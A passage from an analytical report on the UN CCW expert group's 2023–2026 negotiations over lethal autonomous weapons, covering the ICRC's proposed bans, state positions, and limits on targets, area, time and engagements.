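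| Requires effects to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | Close to the ban on unpredictable weapons, but a requirement and not a ban |
| No clause | The ICRC's ban on weapons that target people |

The ICRC had already objected to the approach taken in the first three rows. In 2023 the Group concluded that states must not use autonomous weapons that are incapable of complying with IHL. The ICRC replied that this "adds nothing to existing legal frameworks". The conclusion applied only to use, arguably left out weapons that are unlawful only in some circumstances, and gave no guidance on which weapons it covered.

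The July draft met part of this criticism. Its opening clause banned the weapons themselves, and the clause on effects dealt with weapons that are lawful in one place and unlawful in another. But the draft still did not name any type of weapon. A government confident in its own munition could accept all three restatements and carry on as before. The clause on effects also depended on what IHL requires, and states disagree about that.

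The other two clauses had wording problems. "Appropriate control or human judgement" left it unclear whether a weapon needed one or both. Many delegations wanted to insert "human" before "control", while others replied that "control" alone reflected the existing consensus. The clause on predictability applied all four adjectives to the weapon's effects, although an investigator needs to trace how the system produced them.

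In its opening statement in March, the ICRC called for bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. It repeated on 6 June that states should prohibit systems that target human beings. In August, several delegations asked for stronger language against such weapons, while others said that no new prohibitions were needed. Varella's editorial on the August session does not report any ICRC remark on these clauses.

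### Is existing law enough?

In August, Russia and the United States objected to the sentence on predictability. Russia's delegation said that some states considered the four qualities necessary, while others thought the Group should not discuss them because they are not legal categories. It proposed deleting the sentence. The American delegation said that existing IHL does not require these qualities and that they would be out of place in a legal instrument (Varella). Many other delegations wanted a shared understanding of the terms before relying on them.

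The United States was right that the four words are not terms of IHL. But the need for predictability follows from existing IHL rules, because a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will hit cannot weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. The same reasoning largely applies to reliability. The case for traceability is weaker, since it mainly helps people who investigate a strike afterwards. The ICRC had seen similar wording fail in 2023, when most delegations supported it but the Group left it out of its conclusions.

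In March the American delegation argued that the problem is misuse, not the weapon, and that it is not necessarily possible to control the effects of any weapon. According to Acheson, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group, replied that control over effects is central to the ban on indiscriminate weapons. Switzerland's delegate said the Group had met for ten years because these machines would do something only people had done before. Austria's delegate argued that new prohibitions need not come from IHL alone, since human rights and ethics also matter.

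The argument that a weapon should not be banned just because people can misuse it makes sense for a rifle, whose owner can know what lawful use looks like. It fails for a munition that rewrites its own target profile, because users cannot be ordered or trained to use it properly. The argument is stronger against the proposed ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, since at least a few lawful uses are imaginable.

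The United States and nine other states proposed draft articles that based their prohibitions on existing IHL. Articles drafted this way could ban all anti-personnel autonomous weapons only if the sponsors accepted that IHL already forbids every one of them, which the ICRC does not claim. A list of what IHL already prohibits can still be useful, and the ICRC itself wants new rules partly to clarify how IHL applies. Neither the ICRC's opening statement in March nor Varella's accounts of June and August record an ICRC response to the draft articles.

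On 6 June, the ICRC encouraged the Group to go beyond restating IHL and work out which bans and restrictions are required by IHL and international law more broadly, while also taking ethics into account. In August, Russia, the United States, India, Israel and a few others insisted on language the Group had agreed in earlier years. Pakistan's delegate replied that the Group could have readopted its old conclusions on the first day and gone home, but that it now had the benefit of hindsight and of comments from organisations such as the ICRC. The delegate was discussing another section of the text, so the remark shows respect for the ICRC's advice but doesn't endorse either of the bans it proposed.

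The Group of 16, which includes Argentina, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, repeated the ICRC's point that existing IHL does not answer all the humanitarian, legal and ethical questions. It drew a broader conclusion than the ICRC had, asking for elements from human rights law, arms trade rules and environmental regulations.

### The bans up to September 2026

The revised text of November 2024 addressed some of these criticisms. As Digital Watch notes, it prohibited the use of systems without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". This wording added "human" and removed the ambiguous "or". According to Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'*, a briefing for the March 2025 session, the text kept the four terms on predictability, but it did not clearly require users to understand the system and did not deal adequately with anti-personnel weapons.

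By December 2025 the GGE on LAWS had weakened the text. The new draft no longer banned systems without human judgement and control, saying only that such judgement and control "is needed", and it omitted the four terms. It still banned the use of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as IHL requires, in nearly the same wording as the July 2024 draft. A separate measure said states should prevent a system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. This would address the munition over the farmland, but only as something states "should" do. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* says some participants at a January 2026 consultation asked for the four terms to be restored and for an explicit ban on targeting people.

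The terms returned in the draft report of July 2026, but now applied to the weapon's operation and functioning. This was closer to the ICRC's test than the 2024 wording. In its August working paper, the ICRC defended the paragraph containing these terms, along with the ban based on effects, and did not propose its own two-part ban again.

The ICRC tried once more to ban weapons that target people. Its proposed paragraph 35 bis described them almost as its 2024 submission had, but covered only development and use, leaving out production, stockpiling and transfer. The ICRC also warned that armed groups might acquire or modify these weapons, and that police and security forces might use them, though human rights law allows such forces to use force only as a last resort. In an advocacy paper the same month, the ICRC (2026) rejected the claim that new weapons are more humane, since today's most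 technologically advanced conflicts have brought widespread devastation. That is a reason to distrust such promises, but it does not isolate the effect of autonomy. Even the ICRC's allies expected the ban to take time. Stop Killer Robots (2026) listed the prohibition of anti-personnel systems among matters for future negotiations that the Group was not discussing.

Evidence from the last session indicates that the Group did not accept the proposal. In den Bosch did not mention it when he went through the main changes to the draft on 3 September (United Nations transcript). He removed a paragraph on manufacture, under which, in the December version, states were to refrain from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language and that "should" might have weakened existing obligations. Austria and Brazil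 regretted the deletion. In den Bosch kept the disputed terms on predictability in that day's draft and added an explanation of them.

The following week, in den Bosch said the prohibitions in the adopted report related to the application of IHL, and again did not mention a ban on targeting people. Russia had joined the consensus but told the same meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for additional prohibitions, a position that rules out paragraph 35 bis. Panama's delegate regretted that elements critical to protecting the victims of armed conflict were missing.

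Türkiye had been cautious even about the prohibitions that remained. Before the adoption, its delegate stated for the record that paragraphs 31, 32 and 34, among others, reflect existing obligations and apply to each state only as far as it is already bound (United Nations transcript). Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the rules on attacks, and its delegate added that accepting the wording did not mean recognising it as settled customary law. The ICRC's complaint that restating the law adds nothing was slightly too harsh, because a state outside the Protocol evidently thought that an unqualified restatement might give it new obligations.

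## Limits on targets, place, time and scale

The ICRC's two proposed bans could still allow a munition that targets only tanks and runs software that does not change after launch. Such a munition could still kill a family driving past a tank, or hit a lorry that its seeker misidentifies as a tank. The ICRC therefore also proposed limits on how armed forces use autonomous weapons that are not banned. The July 2024 text had similar limits but let states decide how strict to make them.

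### What the user has to foresee

Even when a weapon is predictable and aimed only at objects, the user does not know exactly what it will strike, when or where. In its March 2024 submission, the ICRC says this leaves "residual challenges" in applying IHL to a particular attack.

How much the user has to foresee depends partly on what counts as an attack. If a weapon can strike eight times, opinions differ on whether the whole mission is one attack or each strike is a separate one. The ICRC argues in its December 2025 paper that each time the weapon selects and engages a target is a separate attack, and that each attack begins at activation, the last moment at which a person can judge whether it is lawful. It notes that the CCW's protocol on mines similarly applies several rules on attacks from the moment someone lays the mine. On this view, the user must be satisfied at activation that every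 strike the weapon might carry out, anywhere in its area and until it stops, would be lawful. The ICRC concludes that a user can make this judgement only under strict constraints on the weapon and its surroundings.

Armed forces already impose many such constraints, according to the same paper. They generally use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, and mostly in places without civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and operators supervise almost all of them in real time, with mines the main exception. The ICRC's limits would make much of this practice compulsory, so they would restrict future uses more than present ones. The ICRC wants the limits adopted soon because armed forces are investing in loitering munitions and widening the range of targets.

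### The ICRC's list and the Chair's

The ICRC's submission and the first rolling text, which the United Nations reproduced in the Chair's summary, cover almost the same subjects.

| Subject | ICRC submission, March 2024 | Rolling text, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Only military objectives by nature | Limit the types of targets |
| Place and situation | Limit both, including to avoid concentrations of civilians or civilian objects | Limit the geographical scope |
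| Time | Limit the time of operation | Limit the duration |
| Number of strikes | Limit the number of engagements | Limit the scale and the number of engagements |
| Human intervention | Allow a user to supervise, intervene and deactivate, as far as feasible | Allow an operator to deactivate the weapon "and/or" build in self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization |
| Weapons that nobody can stop in time | Require self-destruction or self-neutralization, with self-deactivation as a back-up | No separate rule |

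Limits on place and time reduce the number of things that can pass in front of the sensors, and leave less time for circumstances to change. A cap on engagements limits how many times the weapon can repeat a mistake, though it does not prevent the first one. The cap also makes proportionality easier to judge. The ICRC accepts that a user may consider the military advantage of several strikes together if they belong to one operation, such as an attack by loitering munitions on the radars of an air-defence system. If the strikes are unconnected, the user has to weigh each one separately, so using a weapon capable of thirty such strikes would require thirty judgements in advance.

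Supervision helps the user meet the duty to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The ICRC asks for it only "to the maximum extent feasible", because an operator may lose contact when the enemy jams the radio link. If nobody can stop the weapon in time, it must destroy or neutralise itself once it no longer serves its military purpose. The back-up is a part that runs out permanently, such as a battery. The ICRC took this wording from the mines protocol. A timer cannot detect when a military purpose has ended, so the user would have to estimate that in advance too.

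The submission also allows an exemption for weapons with an autonomous mode when their crews are not using it. For example, the limits would not apply to a ship's gun with an automatic mode whenever its crew chose each target.

The July text said that states "must" apply its limits, but it gave no values and no criteria for setting them. A state that let a munition search 5,000 square kilometres for a week would have limited both area and duration. The words "and/or" also allowed a state to fit a self-destruct timer without giving the operator any means of stopping the weapon, even where such means were feasible. Article 36 welcomed the clauses but cautioned against seeing deactivation mechanisms as a solution in themselves. The caution was fair, because a munition set to destroy itself after two hours can still do a great deal of harm before then.

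### The advice of 6 June

Before in den Bosch wrote his draft, the ICRC recommended at the consultation for observers that the Group set out the limits on area, duration and targets in more detail, as Varella recorded. It suggested restricting targets to objects that are military by nature, and not operating autonomous weapons in areas where civilians or civilian objects are present.

The second suggestion went further than the ICRC's submission, which refers to avoiding "concentrations" of civilians. An isolated farmhouse, for example, is a civilian object but not a concentration of civilians. Taken literally, the June advice would keep autonomous weapons out of nearly all inhabited land. Varella may have left out a qualification when paraphrasing it, but the ICRC's 2025 paper also recommends using these weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.

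In August, delegations welcomed the use of language the Group had previously agreed, but some wanted the Group to decide on specific limits for targets, duration, area, scale and engagements. The Chair's summary names no speakers in this part of the discussion, so it does not show whether the ICRC repeated its June advice after seeing the Chair's clauses.

The ICRC did not propose figures either. The CCW's mines protocol does use one, requiring most anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery to self-destruct within 30 days. A single limit on the area an autonomous weapon may search would work less well, because searching ten square kilometres of desert poses very different risks from searching ten of suburb. A criterion such as the absence of civilians can be applied to different places, but the July text included no such criterion.

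### Why area and time matter together

A hypothetical example shows how the limits interact. Suppose a munition searches for a type of military lorry, and civilian lorries that match its target profile appear at an average rate of 0.02 per square kilometre per hour. The expected number of encounters, N, is this rate multiplied by the area and duration of the search. If the lorries arrive independently and the rate stays constant, the chance of at least one encounter is 1 − e^(−N), where e is about 2.718.

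| Area | Time | Expected encounters | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km² | 2 hours | 1 | 63% |
| 25 km² | 30 minutes | 0.25 | 22% |
| 4 km² | 2 hours | 0.16 | 15% |
| 4 km² | 30 minutes | 0.04 | 4% |

A strict limit on either area or time leaves a considerable risk, but strict limits on both reduce it to 4 per cent. It would be hard to judge the danger to civilians from a limit on duration alone.

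Treating arrivals as independent simplifies the calculation, but people fleeing a battle often travel in convoys. If the same number of lorries came in groups of ten, the chance of an encounter on the largest mission would fall from 63 to about 10 per cent, but any encounter would involve ten lorries at once. A cap on engagements could then save most of the convoy.

The ICRC holds that activating a weapon against troop carriers is an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it. A 63 per cent chance of that happening surely meets this test, but a 4 per cent chance is arguable, and the ICRC gives no threshold. A state could therefore fly the largest mission in the table, comply with the July clauses on area and duration, and still break existing law as the ICRC understands it.

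The limits also reduce military effectiveness. If enemy lorries appear at random too, the smallest mission will find only one twenty-fifth as many as the largest. The loss is much smaller for a commander who already knows roughly where the enemy is.

### Military objectives by nature

The limit on targets instead lowers the rate of 0.02 itself. Article 36 noted about the July text that fewer types of target could mean fewer civilian vehicles that happen to match the profile. The ICRC's version of the limit is more exact and has caused more dispute.

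Under IHL, an object can be a military objective because of its nature, location, purpose or use, as long as destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A tank is a military objective by nature. A hill can become one because of where it is (location), a bridge because enemy forces are about to cross it (purpose), and a hotel while troops are sleeping in it (use). The ICRC would let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military objectives by nature, which would allow attacks on the tank but not on the hill, the bridge or the hotel.

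Israel's delegation objected to this idea in March 2024. According to Acheson, it argued that IHL gives no basis for saying that lawful military objectives "should as a matter of principle be treated differently" when the weapon is autonomous. Israel was right about the definition of a military objective, which does not rank objectives, so a hotel full of soldiers can be as lawful a target as a tank.

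The ICRC has since explained its reasons more fully in its August 2026 working paper, though not in a direct reply to Israel. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a short time. The bus can be a military objective while the soldiers are aboard, but it is protected again once it returns to purely civilian use. Someone who activates a weapon against such buses cannot know whether they will be carrying troops an hour later.

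The December 2025 paper describes two further difficulties. Whether an object is a military objective by purpose depends on how the enemy intends to use it, which sensors cannot measure. And vehicles that soldiers have taken over look like those civilians still drive. A weapon that searches for utility trucks used by soldiers may well strike the same kind of truck carrying people fleeing. A weapon triggered by the sonar signature, shape and course of a type of military submarine is much less likely to strike a merchant ship.

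This answers Israel without contradicting its reading of the definition. The ICRC only has to show that the user of an autonomous weapon would find it hard to know whether soldiers are still on a bus, not that a bus full of soldiers is a less lawful target than a tank. The argument is weaker for a weapon that operates for two minutes on a stretch of road the user is watching, a use that a complete restriction would also forbid. But a complete restriction has the advantage that soldiers can apply a list of tanks, radars and warships more easily than a test of how quickly a bus's status might change.

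Military nature is also an imperfect guide. An army may convert an armoured personnel carrier into an ambulance, which IHL protects even though its outline and heat may hardly have changed. A tank parked beside a school is still military by nature, but the harm to the children may make the attack disproportionate. The ICRC claims only that the rule lowers the risk, so it also wants limits on place and time.

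A military would have to give up autonomous attacks on bridges, occupied buildings and commandeered trucks, though it could still attack them with weapons that a person aims. Under the definition of September 2026, a munition that personnel send against one particular bridge may not count as autonomous. The rule would restrict a military most when its enemy moves in civilian vehicles and jams the links between operators and their weapons. It would make little difference to an army facing tanks, but it could bar an army fighting an armed group with pick-up trucks from using autonomous weapons against most of the targets it wanted them for. The rule could also give such groups another reason to use civilian vehicles, which would put civilians at greater risk from every other kind of weapon.

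### New reviews for modified weapons

A limit on targets is only as reliable as the software that applies it, and armed forces update software often. Additional Protocol I requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The July 2024 draft said states should conduct these legal reviews but did not mention later changes to a weapon.

On 6 June, according to Varella, the ICRC advised states to focus on modifications that would alter a system's function or effects. Under this test, a larger warhead or an addition to the target profile would require a review but a new coat of paint would not, so lawyers need not review every minor update. Retrained software is harder to classify, because engineers would have to test the new version before they knew whether it needed a review. For example, they might retrain a munition to recognise tanks in snow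 and, without noticing, make it more likely to mistake buses for tanks.

By December 2025 the GGE on LAWS had text, close to the ICRC's advice, under which states should ensure a review of any modification with "a significant impact" on how a system identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. On 3 September 2026, Peru's delegate said it was particularly important to keep the provisions on legal reviews, including for modified systems (United Nations transcript). The next day the delegate of Türkiye, which is not a party to the Protocol, said her statement about each state's existing obligations also applied to these reviews (United Nations transcript).

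### The limits after 2024

The December 2025 text set a clearer test, under which the people responsible for using a weapon should be able to anticipate and control its effects adequately, including by restricting target types, duration, area and number of engagements. A state that let a munition roam for a week would have struggled to meet that standard. But the text replaced the "must" of July 2024 with "should", and its "and/or" still let states choose between deactivation and self-destruction.

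The July 2024 version did not restrict targets to military objectives by nature. The ICRC identifies this restriction in the May and December 2025 versions, but the December wording is looser than that. Under the December text, states would keep autonomous weapons within "a defined perimeter" and restrict their use to "military objects", a term IHL does not define. The ICRC evidently understood it to mean objects that are military by nature, but a state could have argued that a bus was a military object while it was carrying soldiers.

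The restriction was gone from the draft report of July 2026. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists one version in between, dated 5 June. In its working paper, the ICRC did not name the states that wanted the restriction removed, but said that its removal, together with the lack of a ban on targeting people, significantly undermines the text. The ICRC proposed a new paragraph 36(b) bis to restrict the use of LAWS to "military objectives by nature", which would have been clearer than the December wording. It otherwise supported the measures in paragraph 36 and warned the Group not to lose their detail.

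During the last week, in den Bosch split one of the measures in two because some delegations saw its opening words as the central point. He kept the rest because many others considered it essential (United Nations transcript, 3 September). That afternoon, India's delegate said the measures in paragraph 37 and those on reducing risk needed more discussion, and that some measures still had to be made workable for armed forces.

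Before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate stated for the record that her government does not read paragraph 36D as preventing a weapon from acting autonomously within mission parameters that a person has already authorised. The ICRC could accept much of that, since it does not ask for direct control at every stage either. But Türkiye's reading sets no limit on how wide those parameters may be, whereas the ICRC's proposals were meant to set one.

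When in den Bosch presented the adopted report the following week, he said that it specified how people exercise control and judgement, along with "relevant measures" (United Nations transcript). He did not mention military objectives by nature then or in his 3 September account of the changes, so the Group probably did not restore the restriction. He did not give the final wording on area, duration or the number of engagements in either speech. Austria complained about deleted paragraphs but did not identify them.
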